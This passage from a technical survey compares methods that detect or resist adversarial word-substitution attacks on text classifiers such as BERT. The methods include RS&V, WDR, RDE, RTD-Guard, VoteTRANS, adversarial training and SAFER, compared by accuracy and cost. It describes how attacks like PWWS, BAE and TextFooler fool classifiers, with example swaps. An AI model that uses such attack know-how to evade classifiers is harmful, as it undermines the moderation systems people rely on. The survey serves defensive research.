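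RAPID detected between 57.6% and 97.3% of the attacks in the same 12 tests and had the highest rate in each, but it had an advantage because its detector was trained on these three attacks. It detected only 60% to 65% of attacks by CLARE, which was not in its training. The paper also repeats RS&V's 12 detection rates as the results of two RAPID variants, which looks like a copying error.

Yang and Li also had ChatGPT write 100 adversarial texts for each dataset. RAPID labelled more of them correctly than RS&V on every dataset: 72% against 59% on AG's News, 61% against 49% on Yahoo! Answers, 74% against 37% on SST-2 and 82% against 58% on Amazon. A language model can rephrase a text freely, so these attacks may not depend on a few fragile words as synonym-search attacks do.

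*Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026) also uses RS&V as a baseline, but for images. It replaces synonym substitution with random noise on every pixel, so its results don't carry over to text.

### Watching the classifier react to single words

Several detectors change or remove chosen words and measure the effect on the classifier's output. WDR (word-level differential reaction) deletes each word in turn, records how the classifier's scores change, and passes the whole pattern of changes to a second classifier trained to tell benign and adversarial patterns apart.

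This detector must be trained on attacked texts, and it calls the victim classifier L + 1 times for a text of L words. A 44-word news item therefore takes 45 calls and a 161-word review takes 162, while RS&V takes 26 for either.

GradMask makes fewer calls to the classifier because it first uses gradients to find the words with the most influence on the prediction. It then masks one or two of them and measures the change in confidence. Computing the gradients requires access to the classifier's parameters. The gap-filling approach described earlier is MLMD, from *Masked Language Model Based Textual Adversarial Example Detection* (2023).

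*Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks* compares these detectors on BERT under four attacks, two of which misspell words. On AG's News and IMDB, WDR's accuracy and F1 ranged from 0.90 to 0.97 and GradMask's from 0.87 to 0.97. FGWS has no results for the two misspelling attacks because it could not find synonyms for some of the misspelled words. RS&V would have the same difficulty, since a misspelled word is seldom in WordNet or a table of word vectors, but it could still replace the words around the misspelling.

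TextShield also uses each word's influence on the prediction. It calculates several measures of this influence, mostly from gradients, and feeds them to small neural networks trained on benign and attacked texts. *TextShield* (2023) reports an F1 of 92.7% against PWWS on IMDB, compared with 89.2% for WDR and 80.8% for FGWS. The WDR and FGWS figures come from those methods' own papers, so the differences may partly reflect different test texts.

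GPS is a detector based on the sensitivity measurements of Tuck and Verma, described earlier. A small network takes as input the gradient-based importance and the sensitivity of the 20 most important words, in their original order. Tuck and Verma generated 5,000 texts, half of them adversarial, for training and validation in each of their 18 settings.

They compared GPS with their own reimplementation of TextShield and with a sharpness-based detector. The latter searches for a small change near the input that increases the classifier's loss as much as possible:

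sharpness = (largest loss near the input) − (loss at the input)

The largest loss reachable in a small step tends to be higher for an adversarial text, because such a step can make the classifier much less sure of the text's label. The detector flags texts whose largest loss is above a fixed threshold. Finding this loss takes several rounds of optimisation with access to the model.

No method was best against every attack. GPS with gradient ranking was more accurate than both other detectors in all six tests against DeepWordBug, which misspells words. It wasn't the most accurate in any of the six tests against BERT-Attack. The sharpness-based detector was best in four of those, and TextShield was ahead by a tenth of a point in the other two.

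A detector trained on one attack can also perform poorly on another. A GPS detector trained on DeepWordBug had an F1 of 94.3% on that attack but only 64.9% on BERT-Attack. Training on TextFooler, which replaces whole words as BERT-Attack does, gave 83.9% on BERT-Attack. RS&V avoids this problem because it isn't trained on attacks, although Wang and colleagues did examine its settings on texts attacked with TextFooler.

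### Density inside the classifier

RDE, short for "robust density estimation", doesn't change the text at all. It takes the vector z that the classifier computes just before its final layer, and measures how typical that vector is of the class the classifier has chosen. Yoo and colleagues fit a normal distribution to the training texts of each class. Apart from a constant, the log-density is

−½ (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ),

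where μ is the centre of the class and Σ describes its spread in each direction. A text far from the centre gets a low value, especially if it lies in a direction where benign texts vary little, and RDE flags texts with low values.

Estimating Σ directly is unreliable because BERT's vector has 768 dimensions, so Yoo and colleagues first compress it to 100. They then estimate the centre and spread from the most tightly grouped training texts so that a few outliers don't distort the result. Fitting takes about 25 seconds and uses no attacked texts, and each new text needs only one pass through the classifier. But the operator needs the classifier's internal vectors, which commercial services rarely provide.

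RDE had a higher AUC than FGWS and two simpler detectors in 29 of 30 combinations of dataset, attack and classifier. All four detectors had trouble with short texts. With BERT and a false alarm rate of 10%, RDE detected 96.6% of TextFooler's attacks on IMDB but 66.1% on SST-2, where the texts are shorter. Against PWWS on SST-2, RDE detected 54.3% and FGWS 79.9%, but FGWS detected only 34.7% of the BAE attacks on that dataset.

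That drop occurs because the words that BAE picks to suit the sentence are often common ones. FGWS then has nothing to replace, or replaces words that the attacker didn't change.

### RTD-Guard and its benchmark

RTD-Guard, which Zhu and colleagues introduced in March 2026, searches for words that are out of place. It borrows a model from ELECTRA, a language model trained on a game of substitution. During that training, one network hides about 15% of the tokens in a text and fills the gaps with plausible alternatives, and a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell which tokens are original. RTD-Guard uses the discriminator without further training:

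1. The discriminator gives every token a probability of being a replacement.
2. RTD-Guard masks the five tokens with the highest probabilities.
3. The victim classifier labels the original text and the masked one.
4. If c is the original label, the score is the squared change in its probability: (p(c | x) − p(c | masked x))².
5. RTD-Guard flags the text if the score exceeds 0.09, which corresponds to a change of 30 percentage points.

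In one example, a news item about an email scam mentioned a "fraud squad chief". An attack changed this to "hoax battalion leiter", and the classifier switched its label from science and technology to world news with 54% confidence. When the suspicious tokens were masked, it switched back to science and technology with 96% confidence. That left at most 4% for world news, so the probability of world news fell by at least 50 points and the score was at least 0.25.

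GradMask masks the words that most influence the prediction. In a benign review, these are often the words that express the opinion, and masking several of them can cause a false alarm. RTD-Guard reduces this risk by masking the tokens that ELECTRA scores as least natural, which in benign text are more often names or rare terms. Zhu and colleagues found that GradMask's F1 dropped as it masked more tokens, while RTD-Guard's stayed stable or improved.

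How a detector alters suspicious tokens matters less than which tokens it picks. On AG's News, RTD-Guard's AUC stayed between 96.3% and 98.4% whether it masked the tokens, deleted them, replaced them with an unknown-word marker or had a language model refill them. Finding the right tokens is harder, and RS&V avoids having to do so by making many copies of the text and substituting synonyms at random in each.

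Zhu and colleagues tested the detectors on the attacked texts that Yoo and colleagues had released, with BERT as the victim classifier. The table gives AUC for two of the four attacks and the total run time for 2,444 texts from AG's News. MLE is a simpler variant of RDE. The perplexity detector flags texts that the language model GPT-2 predicts poorly.

| Detector | AG's News: PWWS | AG's News: BAE | IMDB: PWWS | IMDB: BAE | Run time |
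|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTD-Guard | 98.3% | 97.8% | 98.0% | 98.1% | 35 s |
| WDR | 96.9% | 95.8% | 95.3% | 95.7% | 384 s |
| GradMask | 95.6% | 94.5% | 95.6% | 95.2% | 168 s |
| RDE | 95.6% | 95.3% | 94.5% | 95.6% | 64 s |
| MLE | 91.8% | 91.2% | 92.3% | 93.6% | 41 s |
| FGWS | 91.0% | 71.6% | 90.8% | 70.9% | 78 s |
| GPT-2 perplexity | 86.9% | 66.3% | 69.5% | 65.0% | 123 s |

RTD-Guard led in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and attack. The exception was a stricter version of TextFooler on IMDB, where RDE had the higher AUC.

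FGWS's AUC dropped from about 91% against PWWS to about 71% against BAE. Perplexity-based detection was also weak against BAE, because BAE's replacements fit their context. RTD-Guard also relies on context, but its performance barely dropped, probably because it uses ELECTRA's discriminator, which was trained on replacements chosen by a masked language model. BAE also uses a masked language model to choose replacements.

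This benchmark does not include RS&V, and Wang and colleagues did not test RS&V on BAE, so the table can't show whether RTD-Guard is more accurate than RS&V. Yang and Li measured detection rates of 20% to 47% for RS&V against BAE, which suggests a real weakness, but they used different texts and a different setup. *On the Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Efficient Data-free Adversarial Detection* (2023) also omits RS&V and uses MLE, DISP, FGWS and RDE as baselines.

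The benchmark leaves out SST-2, where Yoo and colleagues found every detector weaker. Masking five tokens removes about a ninth of a typical AG's News item, but would remove nearly a third of a 16-word sentence. RTD-Guard also needs a discriminator for the language of the text, and Zhu and colleagues warn that it may fail on multilingual input.

The classifier alone took 8.9 seconds for the 2,444 texts in this test, so RS&V's 26 calls per text would take about 230 seconds, plus a little for looking up synonyms. The same calculation for WDR, with 45 calls for a 44-word text, gives 400 seconds, close to the measured 384. RTD-Guard's two calls per text take 17.8 seconds, and its discriminator takes the other 17.5. With the smallest version of ELECTRA, the total falls to 28.8 seconds, and AUC against TextFooler on AG's News falls only from 98.4% to 97.7%.

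### What each detector needs

In the table, L is the number of words in the text. The last column lists attacks from the tests described so far, including tests by other researchers.

| Detector | Access to the victim classifier | Data and extra models | Classifier calls per text | Attacks tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RS&V | Class scores | WordNet, word vectors, word counts | 26 | GA, PWWS, PSO, TextFooler, HLA, BAE, ChatGPT |
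| DISP | Labels | Attacked texts; two BERT models | 1 on the repaired text | Misspellings, random and neighbouring words, GA, PWWS, PSO, TextFooler, HLA, BAE |
| FGWS | Probabilities | Word counts, WordNet, word vectors; attacked texts for tuning | 2 | GA, PWWS, PSO, TextFooler, HLA, BAE |
| WDR | Class scores | Attacked texts; a trained classifier | L + 1 | PWWS, TextFooler, BAE, misspellings |
| RDE | Internal vectors | Benign training texts | 1 | PWWS, TextFooler, BAE |
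| GradMask | Gradients | None beyond a threshold | 2, plus gradients | PWWS, TextFooler, BAE, misspellings |
| MLMD | Class scores | A masked language model | 1, plus 1 per refilled copy | Word swaps and misspellings |
| Sharpness | Gradients | None beyond a threshold | Several rounds of optimisation | TextFooler, BERT-Attack, DeepWordBug |
| TextShield | Gradients | Attacked texts; trained networks | Several gradient calculations | PWWS, TextFooler, BERT-Attack, DeepWordBug |
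| GPS | Gradients and internal vectors | Attacked texts; a trained network | 21, plus gradients | TextFooler, BERT-Attack, DeepWordBug |
| RTD-Guard | Probabilities | ELECTRA's discriminator | 2 | PWWS, TextFooler, BAE |
| RAPID | Retrains the classifier | Attacked texts | 1, plus an attack search if flagged | PWWS, TextFooler, BAE, PSO, CLARE, DeepWordBug, ChatGPT |

The computation a detector needs depends on more than the number of calls. DISP needs few calls but runs two language models of its own. RAPID needs little computation for texts it doesn't flag, but repairing a flagged AG's News item took about 1.3 seconds in Yang and Li's tests, roughly 160 times the 0.008 seconds for ordinary classification. This matters less if few texts are flagged.

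An operator who rents a classifier through an online service usually can't obtain its gradients or internal vectors, and so can't use RDE, GradMask, GPS or the sharpness-based method. RS&V still works if the service returns only probabilities, not logits, because adding the logarithms of the probabilities gives the same winner. But if the service charges per call, RS&V's 26 calls cost 13 times as much as the two that FGWS or RTD-Guard makes.

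## Detectors that vote one word at a time

A detector can systematically replace one word of a text at a time and record how the classifier's output changes, whereas RS&V changes many random words at once. Nguyen-Son and colleagues built two such detectors, CheckHARD in 2022 and VoteTRANS in 2023.

For each word in the text, CheckHARD makes a set of copies that differ from the input only in that word. It then calculates

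rᵢ = (copies of word i's set whose label differs from F(x)) / (all copies in the set)

and flags the text if rᵢ exceeds a threshold λ for any word. If 8 of 10 substitutes for a word turn a negative review positive, for example, rᵢ is 0.8. The operator sets λ on validation texts. For attacks on a convolutional network (CNN) trained on SST-2, CheckHARD detected 89.2% of PWWS's adversarial texts and 80.2% of BAE's, with false alarm rates of about 12%. FGWS, the detector that replaces rare words, caught 68.5% and 22.0% at about 11%.

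The ratios also show which words the attacker probably changed, something RS&V can't do. In PWWS attacks on a CNN, the attacker had changed the word with the highest rᵢ in 77.3% of the SST-2 texts and 79.2% of the IMDB reviews. A moderator could use this to check a long review quickly. CheckHARD can also correct labels by taking the most common label among the copies whose labels differed from the original's.

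### How VoteTRANS works

VoteTRANS replaces the tuned threshold with a majority vote for each word:

1. Classify the input x and record its label, F(x).
2. Rank the words by their importance to the prediction. Keep all of them, or only a top share α.
3. Take the next word and look up its substitutes in a borrowed attack, such as PWWS.
4. Put each substitute into the original text, and discard any copy that fails the attack's own similarity check.
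5. Classify the remaining copies. If there is a second classifier, add its labels to the list.
6. Flag the text and stop if F(x) is not the most common label, or if it ties for first place.
7. Otherwise return to step 3. Pass the text if no word triggers a flag.

VoteTRANS borrows an attack's word lists and similarity rules but doesn't run its search. It takes WordNet synonyms from PWWS, for example, along with a check that rules out changes to stop words. The published algorithm has no rule for words without valid substitutes, so an implementation should skip them.

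The detector can borrow a different attack from the one that produced the adversarial text. Nguyen-Son and colleagues tried several attacks for detecting PWWS texts aimed at a CNN on AG's News, without a second classifier. Borrowing PWWS itself gave an F1 of 95.2%, and TextFooler gave 91.1%. TextBugger, which mixes misspellings with word swaps, gave 94.6%, so the substitutes don't have to be good synonyms. Checklist, which swaps in neutral names, places and numbers, gave only 41.4%.

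With two classes and one classifier, VoteTRANS flags a text when rᵢ is at least one half for some word. It is then almost the same as CheckHARD with a fixed threshold. It differs from RS&V in several ways:

| | RS&V | VoteTRANS |
|---|---|---|
| Words changed in each copy | Most of the eligible words | One |
| Choice of words | Random | Every word, or the most important ones |
| What the vote adds up | Logits | Labels |
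| Number of votes | One, over 25 copies | One per word, until a word triggers a flag |
| Output | A flag and a label | A flag |

### One swap or several

Replacing one word at a time works well against attacks that change only one word. That word often remains in RS&V's copies, but VoteTRANS holds a separate vote for it, using only copies in which it has been replaced.

If an attack changes several words, each copy VoteTRANS makes replaces at most one of them. In the earlier example of three swaps that each lower the margin by 0.8, undoing one leaves the label wrong, so VoteTRANS misses the attack unless a second classifier catches it. With an 80% chance of replacing each word, RS&V replaces an average of 2.4 of the three swapped words per copy. If each replacement cancels the swap and does no other damage, the average margin is +0.52 and the vote restores the correct label.

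A detector may need to undo only one of an attack's word changes, so VoteTRANS could still work even if, as Zhu and colleagues argue, misleading a classifier usually takes coordinated changes to several words. *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!* (Mosca, Rando-Ramirez and colleagues, 2022), which introduced WDR, gives an example in which an attack changed "worst" to "tough" and "sick" to "silly" in a hostile film review. The margin for the correct label fell from +6.89 to −4.02. Masking "tough" alone brought it back to +3.64, and masking "silly" alone brought it to +2.75.

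If those were the only two changes, the swaps also interact. Masking both words would produce the same text from either version of the review, but adding the effects of masking each word separately gives that text a margin of +10.41 starting from the attacked version (−4.02 + 7.66 + 6.77) and +3.30 starting from the original (6.89 − 3.46 − 0.13). Here the interaction helps a detector that changes one word at a time, because each swap does much less damage without the other.

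An attack that continues after the label flips is harder to undo with a single replacement. In the small high-confidence test on AG's News described earlier, the rival detector was WDR, whose F1 fell to 25.0%, against 79.2% for VoteTRANS. The IMDB results are more reliable because they use 500 texts at each confidence level, and on IMDB VoteTRANS's lead over WDR grew from 4.2 to 18.4 points as the minimum confidence rose from 60% to 90%.

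### Why one word is enough to raise an alarm

VoteTRANS flags a text if any word's vote goes against the original label. This helps it find attacks, since it doesn't need to know which word the attacker changed, but it also gives every word in a benign text a chance to cause a false alarm. If word i does so with probability aᵢ, and the words are independent, then

false alarm rate = 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) … (1 − a_L).

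If each word has a 0.1% chance of causing a false alarm, the false alarm rate is 3.9% for a text of 40 words and 21% for one of 240. In practice, long texts don't have more false alarms. The rates given earlier for DistilBERT imply that the chance per word falls from about 1.3% on Rotten Tomatoes to 0.19% on AG's News and 0.02% on IMDB, probably because a single word matters less in a long text.

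Checking fewer words reduces false alarms. The table shows results for PWWS attacks on a CNN trained on IMDB, with RoBERTa as the second classifier. The false alarm rates are again calculated from F1 and the detection rate.

| Share of words checked | Detection rate | False alarm rate | F1 | Time per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 81.6% | 1.6% | 89.1% | 0.28 s |
| 5% | 92.4% | 2.7% | 94.7% | 0.47 s |
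| 10% | 97.6% | 4.5% | 96.6% | 0.91 s |
| 100% | 98.8% | 8.3% | 95.4% | 8.94 s |

Checking the remaining 90% of the words raises the detection rate by only 1.2 points but nearly doubles the false alarm rate. Stopping at 10% is therefore better on this dataset, even if computing time doesn't matter.

### Results against FGWS and WDR

Nguyen-Son and colleagues compared VoteTRANS with FGWS and WDR in 14 combinations of classifier, dataset and attack. In the main comparison, WDR was trained on PWWS attacks on DistilBERT with IMDB reviews, then applied to the other combinations without retraining. The mean F1 was 93.0% for VoteTRANS, 85.4% for WDR and 77.5% for FGWS. The WDR and FGWS figures match those Mosca and colleagues had published.

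VoteTRANS had two advantages in this comparison: a second classifier, and a borrowed attack that matched the real one. The second advantage made little difference to the average. If VoteTRANS borrows PWWS in every test, its mean F1 is still 91.4%. The choice matters more for short texts, as these F1 scores with DistilBERT show:

| Dataset and attack | FGWS | WDR | VoteTRANS, matching attack | VoteTRANS, PWWS |
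|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, TextFooler | 86.0% | 94.2% | 97.8% | 97.7% |
| IMDB, BAE | 65.6% | 88.0% | 97.7% | 96.3% |
| AG's News, BAE | 55.8% | 81.0% | 85.8% | 85.3% |
| Rotten Tomatoes, PWWS | 78.9% | 74.1% | 83.8% | 83.8% |
| Rotten Tomatoes, BAE | 29.4% | 68.5% | 79.1% | 65.5% |

When WDR learned from AG's News instead, it slightly outperformed VoteTRANS against BAE on that dataset, with an F1 of 86.4%.

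VoteTRANS's lower F1 against BAE has different causes on the two shorter datasets. On Rotten Tomatoes, it missed 39% of the attacks when it borrowed PWWS. On AG's News, it caught 93% of the attacks, but the scores imply a false alarm rate of about 25%, compared with 7% in the test against PWWS. Both AG's News tests used the same detector, so the difference must come from the benign texts, which were the originals of the attacked ones. BAE probably succeeds mainly on texts already close to the decision boundary, and VoteTRANS often flags such texts even before they are attacked.

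### What the second classifier adds

A second classifier helps because an unaware attacker fits the text to the victim classifier alone, so another model will often still label it correctly. These are VoteTRANS's results for PWWS attacks on a CNN, using 250 adversarial and 250 benign texts from AG's News:

| Additional classifiers | Detection rate | False alarm rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8% | 4.4% | 95.2% |
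| LSTM (an older neural network) | 98.8% | 7.2% | 95.9% |
| RoBERTa | 99.2% | 6.4% | 96.5% |
| LSTM and RoBERTa | 98.4% | 3.7% | 97.4% |
| BERT and ALBERT | 98.4% | 1.6% | 98.4% |

The tie rule probably explains why one additional classifier raises the false alarm rate and two lower it. With one additional classifier, every copy receives two labels. If the CNN labels every copy business news and RoBERTa labels every copy science and technology, the vote is tied and VoteTRANS flags the text at the first word, although no substitution changed either model's label. With two additional classifiers, a single model that disagrees is outvoted by the other two.

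When the vote is tied, VoteTRANS in effect tests whether two models disagree about the text. *Repairing Adversarial Texts through Perturbation* (2022) calls it problematic to flag a text just because two models give it different labels. Its detector measures how far the models' outputs diverge and applies a threshold, which can also catch an attack that fools both models.

An operator who has enough compute to run RoBERTa on every copy might do better to use it as the main classifier. On SST-2, CheckHARD with RoBERTa as the second classifier raised the CNN's accuracy on benign text from 81.9% to 88.3%, but RoBERTa alone reached 95.3%. With RoBERTa as the victim classifier and XLNet, another language model, as the second classifier, CheckHARD's corrections lowered accuracy on benign text from 95.3% to 89.0%. The second classifier is more useful when the operator has to protect a system they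 can't replace.

### The cost of checking every word

With RoBERTa as the second classifier, VoteTRANS needed an average of 216 predictions per AG's News text and 1,151 per IMDB review, counting both classifiers. Without the similarity check and early stopping, it would need about 911 and 5,166. RS&V needs 26 for a text from either dataset. Zhu and colleagues left VoteTRANS out of their main benchmark because it needs so many predictions.

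The averages understate how much computation VoteTRANS needs for ordinary traffic, because half of the test texts were adversarial and it usually stops early on those. It took 0.37 seconds for an adversarial IMDB review and 17.5 seconds for a benign one. If time is proportional to the number of predictions, a benign text needs about 410 predictions on AG's News and 2,260 on IMDB. VoteTRANS can process the words in parallel, but stopping early then saves less computation.

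Checking only the most important words takes far fewer predictions. With 12% of the words on AG's News, VoteTRANS needed 32 predictions and had an F1 of 93.9%. With 5% on IMDB, it needed 61 and had an F1 of 94.7%. These counts can't include ranking the words, which takes about one call to the victim classifier per word, or roughly 43 calls on AG's News and 242 on IMDB. Those calls take little time with a small CNN but could be expensive with a service that charges per call.

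CheckHARD avoids the ranking by choosing words at random. On IMDB, using 3% of the words made it 39 times as fast as using all of them but lowered its F1 from 91.6% to 85.7%. Nguyen-Son and colleagues compared both methods for VoteTRANS and found that ranking gave better results at every share of words they tested, especially the small ones.

### Are RS&V's settings hard to choose?

Neither the CheckHARD paper nor the VoteTRANS paper tests RS&V. Nguyen-Son and colleagues considered its substitution rate p, number of votes k and stop-word share s hard to optimise on a validation set, so they preferred FGWS, whose frequency threshold can be set automatically.

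The objection is only partly convincing. In tests by Wang and colleagues, accuracy was stable for k above about 10 and p above 60%, so neither needs a precise value. Detection was more sensitive to the stop-word share, and got worse when s rose above 2%. But these tests covered only TextFooler attacks on a Word-CNN with AG's News, and they used different values of p and s for IMDB. An operator with a new dataset would therefore need attacked texts to check the settings.

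The search is manageable. Testing five values of p and five of s on 1,000 texts, with k fixed at 25, takes 650,000 classifier calls, which would take about 40 minutes at the speed Zhu and colleagues measured for BERT on AG's News. CheckHARD also needs validation data to set its threshold. VoteTRANS has no threshold, but the operator still has to choose a borrowed attack, any additional classifiers and the share of words to check.

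For PWWS attacks on BERT, VoteTRANS has a published F1 of 97.4% on IMDB and 94.6% on AG's News, compared with 95.4% and 88.8% for RS&V. These scores don't show which detector is more accurate, because RS&V's F1 may be lower only because its test had a smaller share of adversarial texts. Half of the texts in VoteTRANS's test sets were adversarial, while PWWS fooled BERT on only about 200 of the 1,000 AG's News texts in RS&V's test.

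## Compared with adversarial training and with transforming every input

Unlike RS&V, adversarial training and input transformation do not flag texts that look attacked. Several transformation methods also vote over randomly altered copies of the text, so they differ from RS&V mainly in how the classifier is trained and what is reported to the operator. Some also have a mathematical guarantee that RS&V lacks.

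### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ that minimise the average loss L, a measure of how wrong the classifier's predictions are. Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst altered version of each text:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(v(x) + δ), y) ]

Here v(x) is the sequence of word vectors for the text x, y is the correct label for x, and δ is a change of size at most ε to those vectors. The inner maximum represents the attacker, and the outer minimum represents the defender.

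Projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates the inner maximum in several steps. Each step moves δ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, then scales it back if it has grown larger than ε. Researchers developed this method for images, where a pixel can change by a tiny amount. Words are discrete, and most points near a word's vector don't correspond to any word. Text methods deal with this in different ways:

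- **Searching among real words.** The fast gradient projection method (FGPM), which two of the RS&V authors helped to develop, estimates how much a synonym w′ would raise the loss by multiplying the gradient by the displacement v(w′) − v(w). One gradient calculation can therefore rank all the candidates. A2T, a 2021 method by Yoo and Qi, also uses gradients to choose words, which makes it cheap enough to generate new adversarial texts during training.
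- **Searching between synonyms.** ASCC takes weighted averages of the vectors of a word and its synonyms. The real synonyms are the corners of this region, so a classifier that handles the whole region also handles them.
- **Adding noise in any direction.** FreeLB and similar methods change the vectors without consulting a synonym list. Their developers mainly wanted to improve accuracy on ordinary text.

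### How much adversarial training helps

Li and colleagues tested these approaches on BERT in 2021, rerunning each attack against every defended model. The attacker could choose from 50 synonyms per word and change up to 30% of the words in an AG's News text or 10% of those in an IMDB review. The table shows accuracy on benign texts and under attack by TextFooler. Data augmentation means adding ready-made adversarial texts to the training set. The last three rows are voting methods described below.

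| Defence | AG's News: benign | AG's News: attacked | IMDB: benign | IMDB: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 19.1% | 92.1% | 10.3% |
| Data augmentation | 94.4% | 38.6% | 91.9% | 19.0% |
| PGD | 94.7% | 24.8% | 93.2% | 26.0% |
| FreeLB | 94.7% | 31.6% | 93.0% | 29.4% |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1% | 51.5% | 93.2% | 45.3% |
| ASCC | 92.3% | 28.2% | 87.8% | 19.4% |
| DNE | 93.9% | 28.7% | 90.4% | 28.0% |
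| SAFER | 94.3% | 31.8% | 91.5% | 39.5% |
| RanMASK | 91.7% | 37.9% | 92.3% | 22.0% |

FreeLB++ removes FreeLB's limit ε and uses more steps. The usual limit is so small that training explores very little of the space around each word. When Li and colleagues raised it from 0.01 to 1 for PGD on AG's News, accuracy under TextFooler rose from 21.8% to 45.2%, and benign accuracy did not fall. For FreeLB++, adding steps helped up to about 30. Beyond that, accuracy declined, probably because the altered vectors no longer resembled the original text.

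ASCC, DNE and SAFER depend on a synonym list, and Li and colleagues deliberately gave the defender a different list from the attacker's. When both used the same list, accuracy under TextFooler on AG's News rose from 28.2% to 39.0% for ASCC, from 28.7% to 44.9% for DNE and from 31.8% to 46.6% for SAFER. RS&V's published results against TextFooler are closer to the same-list case, because RS&V and TextFooler both use counter-fitted vectors. However, RS&V's results against PSO suggest that it doesn't need to share a synonym source with the attacker.

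Newer work has focused on making noise-based training faster. In *Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks*, Yang, Liu and He (2024) found that one PGD step and several PGD steps produced changes with the same sign in over 90% of the vector dimensions. Their method, FAT, therefore takes only one step. It starts in the direction it found for the same text in the previous pass through the training data, because that direction changes little between passes.

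On IMDB, FAT raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 24.5% to 70.8% and left its accuracy on clean text unchanged at 95.0%. On AG's News, accuracy under attack rose from 20.5% to 62.3%. GBDA, an attack that uses the classifier's gradients, reduced ordinary BERT's accuracy to 0.4% on both datasets. With FAT, accuracy under GBDA was 46.8% on IMDB and 26.5% on AG's News.

These figures don't show that FAT is better than FreeLB++. Yang and colleagues used the attacks' default settings, and undefended BERT kept 24.5% accuracy on IMDB, compared with 10.3% in the 2021 benchmark. They also took the results for undefended BERT and most rival defences from another paper.

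FAT did much worse in a later test by Chai and colleagues, who used PHEME, a set of short posts labelled as rumours or not. With BERT as the classifier, FAT lowered the success rate of a word-substitution attack only from 58.3% to 57.1%, while training on adversarial texts lowered it to 48.7%. The posts average 21 words, and the attacks differ from those Yang and colleagues used, but a real moderation system could also face short posts or different attacks. An operator should therefore test adversarial training on their own data before relying on the large gains reported for film reviews.

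### When retraining costs less than voting

Backward passes, which calculate the gradients, take up most of the time in training a large model. In each epoch (a full pass through the training data), ordinary training needs one backward pass per text, PGD with T steps needs T + 1, and FAT needs two. Yang and colleagues report that PGD takes about two hours per epoch for BERT on IMDB's 25,000 training reviews, using one graphics processor. They compare 10 epochs of five-step PGD with 30 epochs of FAT, since both need 60 backward passes per review. At two hours per PGD epoch, either method would take about 20 hours.

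FAT can save time by reusing its changes across epochs. Recalculating them only every second epoch cuts the time to three quarters and lowers accuracy under TextFooler on IMDB from 70.8% to 68.8%. Recalculating them every third epoch cuts the time to two thirds and lowers accuracy to 64.0%.

RS&V needs no training but makes 25 more classifier calls per text than an undefended system. A backward pass takes about twice as long as a forward pass, so a complete training step takes about as long as classifying three texts. Adversarial training with sixty such steps for each of 25,000 reviews would then take roughly as long as 4.5 million classifications. RS&V's extra calls would reach that total after about 180,000 reviews. A large platform receives that many texts quickly, so adversarial training would use less computing time there. RS&V would use less for a small service or a classifier that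 the operator replaces often.

### Removing the attacker's choice of synonym

The Synonym Encoding Method (SEM), which comes from the same research group as RS&V, gives every cluster of synonyms a single code. If "film", "movie" and "picture" share a code, the classifier receives the same input whichever word the writer chose, so an attacker who stays within the clusters can't change the label. SEM requires retraining the classifier on encoded text, but afterwards each text needs only a table lookup and one classifier call.

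Deciding where a synonym cluster ends is difficult. "Good" can mean "fine", and "fine" can mean "thin", but "good" and "thin" aren't synonyms. Giving all three words the same code would remove a distinction the classifier may need, but giving them separate codes would let an attacker replace a word with a synonym from a neighbouring cluster.

Random Substitution Encoding replaces the fixed code with random synonyms in both training and use. This trains the classifier to handle such substitutions, whereas RS&V relies on an ordinary classifier already being stable enough under them. Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble (DNE) takes random weighted averages of a word's vector and its synonyms' vectors, with weights drawn from a Dirichlet distribution. It trains on these averages and combines several predictions for each new text.

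Sample Shielding, by Rusert and Srinivasan, classifies random samples of a text and takes a vote, without substituting synonyms. The method assumes that many samples will omit the few words an attacker changed. It needs no retraining or thesaurus, which makes it attractive for languages with few resources. Like RS&V, it is better suited to long reviews than to single sentences.

A transformation can also try to repair the text. Ge, Hu and Zhao (2023), in *Towards Trustworthy NLP*, based their method, UMPS, on perplexity, which is high when a language model finds a text hard to predict. When PWWS attacked BERT on SST-2, the mean perplexity of the texts rose from 317 to 793. UMPS tries to reverse this rise:

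1. Replace words that are missing from the vocabulary, such as misspellings, with the masked language model's suggestion that is closest in spelling.
2. Find the 10% of words that influence the prediction most.
3. Replace each of them with the WordNet synonym that gives the text the lowest perplexity.

Ge and colleagues compared UMPS with FGWS, the detector that replaces rare words. When PWWS attacked BERT, UMPS restored accuracy to 82.3% on SST-2 and 79.6% on IMDB, compared with 75.4% and 70.0% for FGWS. On benign inputs, accuracy was higher with UMPS than with FGWS on SST-2 (89.6% against 86.2%) but slightly lower on IMDB (91.9% against 92.4%). FGWS was ahead in one case, against PWWS on IMDB with an older type of neural network.

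UMPS ranks words by integrated gradients, which by default sums gradients over 100 steps. This takes more computation than RS&V's 26 calls and requires access to the classifier's parameters, although Ge and colleagues present UMPS as needing no complex computation and imposing no burden on the classifier. UMPS would probably also be weaker against BAE, as the perplexity detector in the RTD-Guard benchmark was.

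### What SAFER guarantees

The benchmarks above show only that particular attacks failed, whereas a certificate proves that no attack within a stated set can succeed. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) derives such a certificate for a classifier that votes over random synonym substitutions.

SAFER defines a perturbation set for each word and makes copies of the input by replacing every word with an independent random draw from its set. It predicts the label that the classifier is most likely to give such a copy, so it counts labels instead of adding logits.

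Suppose an attacker replaces w with a synonym w′. Their overlap is the share of P(w) that also belongs to P(w′), and o(w) is the smallest overlap over all the synonyms available to the attacker. If the attacker can change at most R words, let T be the product of the R smallest values of o(w) in the text. For every possible attacked version x′ and every class c,

|g(x′, c) − g(x, c)| ≤ 1 − T.

This is because the two texts produce many of the same copies. If a copy of x and a copy of x′ are drawn together, an unchanged word can always receive the same replacement in both, and a changed word can do so with a probability of at least o(w). The two copies can therefore be identical with a probability of at least T. Identical copies receive the same label, so the attack can affect only the remaining 1 − T of the probability.

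In the worst case, the attack takes this amount from the correct class y and gives it to the runner-up b. The label is therefore safe if

g(x, y) − g(x, b) > 2(1 − T).

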